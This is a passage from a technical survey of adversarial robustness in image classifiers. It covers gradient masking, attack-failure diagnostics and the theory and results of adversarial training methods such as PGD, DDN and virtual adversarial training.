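Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for similar problems in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. They examined the nine that argued for white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the defences had masking that followed from their design, which Athalye et al. call obfuscated gradients. They describe three causes and a remedy for each.

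**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because part of the model isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forwards but replaces the faulty step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can treat its output as equal to its input. Using the approximation in the forward pass too made the attack much less effective or made it fail.

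**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomly transform the image or switch off parts of the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next, so Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several draws at every step. Against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops units, ten draws per step were enough for the attack to succeed.

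**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long computation before classifying the image, as PixelDefend does when it rebuilds the image with a generative model. Backpropagation multiplies many derivatives together, and the product can become too small or too large to use. To avoid this, the attacker can write the image as $x=h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the defence leaves the outputs of $h$ unchanged, and search over $z$. BPDA was enough against PixelDefend without this step.

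The table gives the accuracy that each defence retained. Budgets and datasets differ, so the rows aren't a ranking.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Earlier accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
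| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | – | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT, which is such an attack, reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute the claims made for them.

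Two rows are weaker evidence about gradients. High-confidence adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier defeated the detector without any gradient repair. For Defense-GAN, the search over $z$ found examples that would fool a perfect version of the defence, but the real version rebuilds images imperfectly, which disrupted the examples. A BPDA attack then succeeded 45% of the time.

### Warning signs and the FGSM–PGD cosine

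Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's gradient, succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images, although it could turn any image into a different one.
- Random sampling within the budget, with $10^5$ points or more, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
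- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was more vulnerable to a black-box attack than to a white-box one, which is a sign of misleading gradients. Its developers' white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made for another model reduced it to 67%.

Most of these signs are either present or absent. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested graded measures on CIFAR-10 models, including the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find for the same image. The two should be similar if the starting gradient is a good guide across the whole perturbation budget. The table shows accuracy at 8/255. SPSA, discussed below, is a gradient-free attack.

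| Model | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| PGD-trained at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| FGSM-trained, after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
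| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

If both perturbations change every pixel value by the full ε, a cosine of 0.72 means that 86% of the changes have the same sign, while a cosine of 0.07 means that about 53% do, which is barely above chance. The cosine clearly separates the PGD-trained model from the FGSM-trained one, whose single-step training had masked its gradient.

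However, a low cosine doesn't prove masking. The ordinary ResNet-18, which PGD fools on every image, has a cosine as low as the overfitted model's. Gomes recommends comparing a model with a robust one of the same architecture.

The cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations is also less sensitive when PGD itself fails. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation have moderate cosines, yet PGD overstates their robust accuracy by about 28 and 34 percentage points, respectively, compared with AutoAttack. If FGSM and PGD follow the same misleading gradient, their perturbations can agree even when neither is close to the best one.

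### Indicators of attack failure

A cosine doesn't tell a developer what to repair. Pintor and colleagues wrote six automatic checks, each linked to a step of the attack:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random changes, as in EOT |
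| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later, failed point | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

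The checks and repairs were applied to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The original attacks had left robust accuracies between 32% and 95%, and the repaired attacks reduced them to between 0% and 9%. PGD attacks on an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one triggered none of the checks, and the models' robust accuracies were 0% and 48% respectively. Most of the seven defences were already known to fail, so the test shows that the checks can diagnose such failures but doesn't measure how common they are.

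Some of these failures had causes other than masking. One ensemble defence had 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 0% under 100 steps. The accuracy of a network with a deliberately irregular loss surface fell from 67% to 9% once the attack used averaged gradients, more steps and a corrected return value. Because these changes were made together, the fall doesn't measure the effect of averaging the gradients alone.

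The choice of loss also affects whether a gradient is useful. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy and with a rescaled difference of logits. The distilled network kept 99% accuracy against the cross-entropy version and 0% against the logit version. On a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, the order reversed, with 3% for cross-entropy and 68% for the logit difference. An evaluator who used only one of these losses would have judged one of the two defences a success.

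The last indicator can wrongly suggest a problem with the model. Six well-regarded robust models triggered it, and the paper calls all six evaluations unreliable. For a model by Carmon and others, APGD without a size limit failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss. But PGD without a size limit fooled the same model on every image that Gomes tested, so the attack's settings were probably at fault.

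### Rounding errors and cycles

Saturation can affect models whose developers never intended it. The gradient of cross-entropy contains the factor $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, making this factor zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) correct for this by rescaling the logits before every step. They choose the scale that makes the most important part of the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. For two classes, this gives a rescaled margin of about 1.28, whatever the original margin was.

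Rescaling the loss greatly strengthened the attack on one CIFAR-10 defence, neural level sets. After 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.12% with the rescaled loss and 40.07% with Carlini and Wagner's logit loss. Under AutoAttack it was 39.77%. For all the other models, rescaling lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Rounding may not be the main reason for these smaller gains, because rescaling also changes the weights on the wrong classes and therefore the direction of the attack.

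PGD can also get stuck even when its gradient is accurate. Suppose the best change to a pixel is +7 levels, but PGD moves in steps of 2. At +6 the gradient is positive and the attack moves to +8, where the gradient is negative and the attack moves back to +6. If every pixel returns to an earlier value at the same time, PGD with a fixed step size will repeat the same points forever.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, stop the attack when it returns to an earlier point and begins to cycle. With a limit of 1,000 steps, this gave exactly the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD on twelve robust models, in 2% to 96% fewer steps. Restarting from a random point after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR models, so cycles mainly waste computation and seem to make the attack miss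 few errors that a restart could find.

Changing the loss can strengthen an attack more than adding steps. On the Carmon model, 1,000 steps of PGD with cross-entropy left 62.0% accuracy. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, 100 steps left 61.6% with cross-entropy and 59.7% with the rescaled loss, close to AutoAttack's 59.5%.

Doldo and colleagues also argue that fixed-step PGD often beats APGD, but their APGD result for this model is suspiciously weak. They report 69.35% robust accuracy with cross-entropy, while Pintor and colleagues measured 59% with the same attack and loss on 100 images. The small sample can't easily explain a ten-point gap, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way.

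### Gradient-free attacks as a control

Researchers can check these repairs with attacks that never compute the input gradient. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class. It starts from a misclassified image and takes small random steps towards the original, keeping the image misclassified. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by comparing the loss at randomly shifted points.

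The main drawback of gradient-free attacks is the number of queries they make to the model. AutoAttack allows Square Attack up to 5,000 queries per image. Boundary Attack generally needs many more because it uses only the class label, which carries less information than a loss. Gomes ran SPSA with 256 samples in each of 15 iterations, or 3,840 samples per image, while the PGD runs used 25 gradient steps.

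For the FGSM-trained model in the table above, the starting gradient was so poor that FGSM left accuracy at 73%, but SPSA reduced it to 2%. The model still made errors within the perturbation budget, and an attacker could find them without backpropagation.

The failure of a gradient-free attack is much weaker evidence. SPSA left 41% accuracy on the gradient-clipped model, while AutoAttack left none. On Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, SPSA did about as badly as PGD and missed many errors that AutoAttack found. SPSA estimates the slope of the same loss, so it can follow that slope in the same wrong direction. *RobustBench* flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks, but Pintor and colleagues warn that this check can't catch every flaw.

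### Vulnerability behind a masked gradient

Defensive distillation proves that a model can lose its useful loss gradient and still keep every adversarial example. For the other defences, a repaired, transferred or gradient-free attack succeeded within the original perturbation budget, which shows that the errors existed. White-box attacks can succeed without the exact gradient of the defended model. The repaired attacks used gradients of logits, averages over random draws or smooth approximations, and these were accurate enough to find errors.

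A model with a masked gradient can still be partly robust. Neural level sets and Feature Scatter both kept about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the audit by Athalye and colleagues, thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, compared with 0% for the encoding alone. But PGD-based adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% at the same budget. The encoded model had trained against a weaker attack that couldn't follow its gradient properly, and it hadn't learned to resist the stronger one.

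## Training on perturbations that follow the gradient

In the ICLR 2018 audit, the two defences without gradient problems both used adversarial training. Standard adversarial training follows the input gradient at every step of the inner maximisation, usually with PGD. The case for it depends on whether PGD finds perturbations close to the worst permitted one, and whether updating the weights using such a perturbation lowers the worst-case loss.

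### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be the highest loss that any permitted perturbation of an image can cause. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains this maximum, Danskin's theorem allows the weight update to treat it as a constant:

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

A small change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation slightly. But $\delta^*$ already maximized the loss, so to first order this shift does not affect the loss.

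The argument can fail when two different perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose A and B both cause a loss of 2, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −1). A small step of size η against A's gradient lowers the loss at A by 5η but raises it at B by η, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step along (−1, 0) would lower both losses by η.

Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction for the worst-case loss, provided it isn't zero. They show that the worst-case loss rises along the positive gradient, but then assume that it must fall in the opposite direction. When several perturbations tie for the maximum, it can rise in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step along the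 negative gradient raises the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients from several perturbations. Their method looks for the best weighted average, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. In the example above, one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's gives (1, 0), and stepping against it lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness faster than PGD early in training, on networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations). PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain.

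PGD also tends to return a local maximum instead of the global one. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the highest point. The update lowers the loss for that set, but it may raise the loss for a perturbation elsewhere in the budget whose loss was already higher. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly cover inexact maxima, but notes that the training works in practice, at least against the type of perturbation it uses.

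### Restarts, capacity and robust accuracy

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the perturbations were almost at right angles to each other. But the losses at the end points were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

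The conjecture has held up fairly well on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack later left a very similar network with only slightly lower accuracy than PGD-20 had left the network of Madry et al. But agreement between restarts doesn't rule out an isolated higher maximum of the loss, as Madry et al. acknowledge. On a small adversarially trained MNIST network, Reluplex did find misclassified inputs closer to the originals than those the gradient attack found.

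The clustered losses also make the problem with ties more relevant. Exact ties may be rare, but many distant maxima have almost equal losses, so a finite weight update can push one above another. PGD starts from a new random point each time an image comes up, so training probably corrects some of these errors in later epochs.

The size of the network mattered a great deal. The table compares a residual network with a version whose layers are ten times wider, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

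| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | PGD-7 | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. When trained on FGSM perturbations instead, both networks had 0% accuracy under PGD attack.

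Small MNIST networks trained with PGD learned to predict the same class for every image, which can be the best solution available. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. If every more useful classifier the network can represent has a worst-case loss above 2.3, training will favour the constant one.

Mądry and colleagues' full-sized MNIST network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, which made them brightness thresholds. If a filter ignores values below 0.5, a pixel at 0.1 can rise by the full budget of 0.3 without changing the filter's output. The pixel's zero gradient isn't gradient masking in this case, because no permitted change to the pixel would affect the filter. When they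 tried to build such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

Robust accuracy has risen considerably since 2017. On CIFAR-10, the Carmon model from the previous section had 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. For ImageNet, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) lists 59.56% under AutoAttack at 4/255 for an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large vision transformer. That model's clean accuracy was 78.53%, compared with 86.13% for the ordinarily trained version.

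### Adversarial training as a penalty on the input gradient

If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, the inner maximisation has an exact answer. By the dual-norm rule, the worst perturbation raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

For example, with a gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.7 under an L∞ limit and by 0.5 under an L2 limit. To first order, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the gradient, which is measured by the L1 norm for L∞ perturbations.

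An L∞ attack on a two-class linear model lowers every margin by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and the training loss depends on the reduced margin. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes this as shifting the data relative to the loss, whereas weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, scales the loss. In the two-pixel model with weights (3, 4), a budget of 1 lowers a margin of 10 to 3 and a margin of 30 to 23. The loss is negligible at 23, so training on that image barely shrinks the weights any further, while weight decay would keep shrinking them.

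Linear models also allow an exact account of how training proceeds. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, July 2026) derives equations that predict the learning curve of L2 adversarial training for generalised linear models as the number of inputs grows. These models, which include least squares and logistic regression, base their predictions on a weighted sum of the inputs. The analysis assumes normally distributed data in one or two classes and a fresh example for every update.

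For least squares, let $r=w\cdot x-y$ be the model's error on an example. An L2 attack can increase the size of this error by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so the worst-case loss is $\tfrac12(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2)^2$. Its weight gradient is

$$\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{|r|}\Big)\,r\,x\;+\;\Big(\frac{\varepsilon|r|}{\|w\|_2}+\varepsilon^2\Big)\,w .$$

The left term is the usual least-squares gradient with a larger learning rate, and the right term is an L2 penalty on the weights. The learning rate and the penalty coefficient both adapt during training. If the error is 1, the weight vector has length 2 and the budget is 0.5, the learning rate doubles and the penalty coefficient is 0.5. Sabelli proves that adversarial training has the same risk, up to constant factors, as ordinary least squares with such an adaptive learning rate and penalty.

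He also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights, although one can in ordinary least squares without noise. In that case, every error is zero at the solution, so the updates stop. The adversarial loss generally stays above zero on every example, so the updates keep disturbing the weights. The analysis stops at any point where $r$ is exactly zero, because the attacker can then raise or lower the prediction with equal effect but opposite consequences for the weights.

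Deep networks aren't linear, so the penalty may not be enough for them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by training a base-sized Swin transformer on clean ImageNet images only, with a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient. Computing the penalty's effect on the weights requires backpropagating through the gradient itself, but there is no search for a perturbation. They compared it with PGD training on the same architecture:

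| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At the largest budget, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the computing time. The gap in robust accuracy grew from 0.42 points to 4.54 as the budget increased, as we would expect if the penalty does not capture the effect of curvature. However, the comparison at small budgets may favor the penalty, because the PGD model was trained on perturbations of size 4/255.

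A method that deliberately shrinks the gradient needs careful testing, since defensive distillation also produced tiny gradients but did not make models secure. Testing with AutoAttack makes it much less likely that this method's robustness is similarly illusory. Robust accuracy also fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew, as it should when attacks are working properly.

The penalty didn't work on every architecture. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. After they replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, which are smooth, the penalty gave nearly the same clean and robust accuracy as PGD training. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so it can be small at the training image, where the penalty measures it, and large just beyond the next switch. PGD also computes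 gradients at points around the image, so it can reach the region where the gradient is large. This probably explains why earlier researchers, who mostly used ReLU networks, thought the penalty was much worse than adversarial training.

### Why the trained networks become more linear

PGD training penalises more than the gradient at the original image. To second order, a perturbation changes the loss by

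$$g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta ,$$

where $g$ is the input gradient and $H$ is the Hessian. If the loss starts flat but soon curves upwards, a multi-step attack can find the higher loss, and the weight update then lowers it. Training on such attacks therefore reduces upward curvature as well as slope. This fits Gomes's finding that FGSM and PGD perturbations agree much more closely on a PGD-trained network than on an ordinary one.

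DeepFool's iteration count is another test of linearity, because the attack needs fewer iterations when the network is nearly linear. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, ran DeepFool on two ResNet-50 networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. On the ordinary network, it took a median of 4 iterations and at most 15, and the perturbations had an L2 length of 0.209. On the adversarially trained network, it took a median of 2 iterations and at most 4, but the length was 3.618, about 17 times as great. Although the adversarially trained network's boundary is farther away, the attack reaches it in fewer steps because the path is straighter.

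Rahmati and colleagues argue that flatter boundaries also help attackers who see only the predicted class. GeoDA, a black-box attack that assumes a nearly flat boundary, did about as well as another black-box attack, HSJA, on the ordinary network and much better on the adversarially trained one. Black-box attacks still needed larger perturbations after adversarial training, but the perturbations grew by a smaller factor than under DeepFool. With few queries, these attacks find larger perturbations than necessary even on the ordinary network, which makes the improvement from training look smaller.

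Adversarial training may not make every network more linear. On CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues used DeepFool, DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack against an ordinary network and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one. DeepFool's median distance was 3.5 times the best of the three on the ordinary network and 1.6 times on the adversarially trained one, as we would expect if the latter is more linear. On MNIST, however, the ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.9 with adversarial training. The brightness thresholds in the adversarially trained MNIST network are a likely reason, because a threshold is flat on one side and steep on the other.

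### Training on the closest adversarial example

A minimum-norm attack can also supply the perturbations for training. Rony and colleagues train on the closest adversarial example that DDN finds and shorten any perturbation that exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and the nearest misclassified points to three images are at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.8 and 3. Their method moves the images by 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and the model still classifies the third correctly. A fixed-budget attack typically moves all three by 1, which can take the first far beyond the decision boundary.

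The two methods divide the training effort differently among images. In a two-class model, an image on the decision boundary has a probability of 0.5 for the true class and a loss of 0.69. The first two images would therefore have similar losses in DDN training, whereas the first would have a much higher loss in PGD training. Danskin's theorem doesn't justify the DDN update, because the closest error doesn't maximise the loss. Rony and colleagues concede this and say they aim to push the boundary away from the image.

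A similar argument does support that aim. Let $d$ be the distance from the image to the nearest error, $\delta^*$ the shortest perturbation and $m$ the margin. If the shortest perturbation is unique and the boundary is smooth there, then

$$\nabla_\theta d=\frac{\nabla_\theta m(x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x m(x+\delta^*)\|_q} .$$

A change to the model's weights that raises the margin at the closest error therefore increases the image's distance to the closest error. For a two-class model, lowering the cross-entropy at that point changes the weights in the same direction. DDN training thus increases the distance for each image whose closest error is within the budget, provided DDN has found the true closest error, but it weights the images differently from the formula.

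Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) directly optimizes the distance from images to the decision boundary. The patent *System and method for max-margin adversarial training* describes a loss that combines a term to increase this distance for correctly classified images with the ordinary classification loss for misclassified ones. A coefficient balances the two terms. The two groups need separate losses because a misclassified image is already on the wrong side of the boundary, and moving the boundary farther away would make the image harder to correct. Each image has its own perturbation length, which changes as the boundary moves.

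Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images for 200 epochs and then on DDN examples for another 30, with 100 attack iterations per update and a maximum L2 perturbation length of 1. Under the strongest of their three attacks, the network was 67.6% accurate at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 39.9% accurate at a budget of 1, compared with 56.1% and 24.4% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. This isn't a fair test of the two training methods, because the latter network appears to be the one trained against L∞ perturbations. Most of the DDN-trained network's advantage could come from training and testing with the same norm.

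In 2016, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, argued against using only the closest errors. For each MNIST image, they followed gradients that raised one wrong class's logit while lowering the true class's, which gave nine directions. They searched along each for the smallest change that caused an error, then enlarged it by 5%. They used these images to fine-tune networks, which they tested on 70,000 held-out adversarial images of 14 types:

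| Fine-tuning images | Error on clean test images | Error on held-out adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | 64.21% |
| Gradient sign | 0.79% | 31.06% |
| Raw gradient | 0.70% | 29.61% |
| Nine directions, smallest errors | 0.68% | 21.10% |
| Nine directions, enlarged by 5% | 0.67% | 14.85% |

Using nine directions also meant using far more images, about 340,000 compared with fewer than 38,000 for the raw gradient, so that comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of having more images. The effect of enlargement is clearer because the last two rows used about the same number of images. But some test images were enlarged in a similar way, which may have favoured the enlargement method.

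Training on larger perturbations reduced adversarial error only up to a point. Rozsa and colleagues grouped the training images by a similarity score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for larger changes. Adversarial error was 13.90% after training on images that scored above 0.9, and 5.17% for scores between 0.25 and 0.5. Below 0.25, it rose to 8.28%, and the error on clean images reached 2.32%.

These error rates are not comparable with modern robust accuracy, because Rozsa and colleagues made the adversarial images in advance using the original networks and didn't attack the fine-tuned ones. A network can learn to resist a fixed set of perturbations and still misclassify images with new ones.

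### Whether a stronger inner attack always helps

Danskin's argument supports training on the strongest attack a developer has the compute to run, but the failure of PGD training on small networks shows that an attack can be too strong for a network to learn from. Friendly adversarial training deliberately weakens the attack by stopping PGD at the first misclassification or a few steps later. If PGD-10 first fools the model at step 3, the training image comes from around step 3. Stopping early saves computation and avoids the extreme losses that can disrupt early training. However, the update no longer targets the worst-case loss, so the network may be less robust to a full-strength attack.

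An inner attack that maximises cross-entropy may miss errors a developer needs to train on, because a correct prediction can have a higher cross-entropy than a wrong one. The attack may then choose a perturbation that the model classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving the attacker and the model different objectives, instead of having one maximise the loss that the other minimises.

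Robey and colleagues also criticise min-max training for robust overfitting. As training continues, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images. Developers can limit this fall by stopping training early. A stronger inner attack would measure the worst-case loss on the training images more accurately, but it wouldn't by itself close the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images.

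With too little data, adversarial training can result in lower robust accuracy than ordinary training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) show this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* for a class of perturbations that people can see. Training on these perturbations did raise robust accuracy when there were enough examples.

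## Training on perturbations chosen without the input gradient

Adversarial training uses the input gradient to choose how to perturb the training images. Researchers can separate the effect of perturbing the images from the effect of following the gradient by also training on perturbations of the same size chosen without it. If these perturbations worked as well, computing the gradient would be unnecessary.

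### Random signs and uniform noise

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this control on MNIST. They trained one maxout network on images in which every pixel value moved up or down by ε at random, and another on noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. They then tested both networks on FGSM examples:

| Training perturbation | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
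| None | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The 17.9% error rate overstates the robustness gained from FGSM training, because the network was tested on the same attack it was trained on, and a network that resists FGSM can still fail completely under PGD. The noise-trained networks still aren't robust, because FGSM already fools them on nearly nine digits in ten, and a stronger attack would fool them on at least as many.

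A random ±ε perturbation has the same size as an FGSM perturbation in every norm. It differs only in its signs, which match the gradient's half the time instead of always. For the gradient (3, 4), the four possible sign patterns change the loss by 7ε, ε, −ε and −7ε, to first order. These changes average zero, and half of the patterns make the image easier to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that, in general, noise with a mean of zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the gradient.

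If each pixel is randomly shifted up or down by a fixed amount, one draw in four matches the FGSM perturbation when the image has two pixels. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, a draw with even half of FGSM's effect practically never occurs. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, FGSM raises the loss by about 22 times the standard deviation of the random change, so such a draw would be 11 standard deviations above the mean. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the hardest examples among all the noisy versions of an image, but random sampling doesn't find these examples.

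Noise still has a second-order effect on the loss. Reversing a perturbation reverses the effect of the loss's slope but not of its curvature, so the curvature's effect doesn't average out.

### Random perturbation training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) compared random and gradient-based perturbations within a single training method in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) penalises how much a perturbation changes the model's output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty needs no label, so VAT can also learn from unlabelled images.

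The divergence has its minimum at the unperturbed image, so its gradient there is zero. VAT therefore takes a tiny step in a random direction, computes the gradient at that point and scales it to length ε. The control, random perturbation training, skips the gradient and scales the random direction itself to length ε. These are the error rates on clean test images:

| Dataset and number of labelled images | No perturbation | Random | VAT |
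|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | – | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST, 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

With all the labels, training on random perturbations achieved 57% of VAT's improvement on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. Random perturbations can therefore make a network more accurate on clean images, even though training on them gave Goodfellow and colleagues' networks almost no protection against FGSM. The gap between random perturbations and VAT was largest with 100 labels, where the results of training on random perturbations also varied much more between runs.

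One possible reason for the gap is that random directions make the weight updates vary more. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights, relative to its mean, was up to three times as large with random perturbations as with VAT's. Miyato and colleagues removed this disadvantage by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations in every update. They also tuned the penalty's coefficient for random training, but left it at 1 for VAT. Random training still had the higher error, and its model was less robust to VAT's perturbations.

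The other reason is that the two methods penalise different quantities. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at the original image, $\lambda_1$ its largest eigenvalue and $d$ the number of pixel values. To second order, the penalties are

$$\text{VAT: } \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_1,\qquad \text{random: } \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_d}{d}.$$

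VAT penalises sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, and random training penalises the average sensitivity over all directions. The probabilities of ten classes add up to 1, so they can change in only nine independent ways, and at most nine of the eigenvalues are above zero. On MNIST, the random penalty is therefore at least 87 times smaller than VAT's for the same ε. A larger weight on the penalty could in principle make up for this, but the best weight that Miyato and colleagues found was only 7.

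### Noise learned during training

Panda and Roy (2019), in *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness*, multiply each training image by a noise template, pixel by pixel. Their method, noise-based prior learning, keeps one template for each position in a batch, 64 in all. The templates start with random values between 0.8 and 1, and after each batch the program updates both the templates and the model's weights to lower the loss. At test time, the model multiplies every image by the average of the templates.

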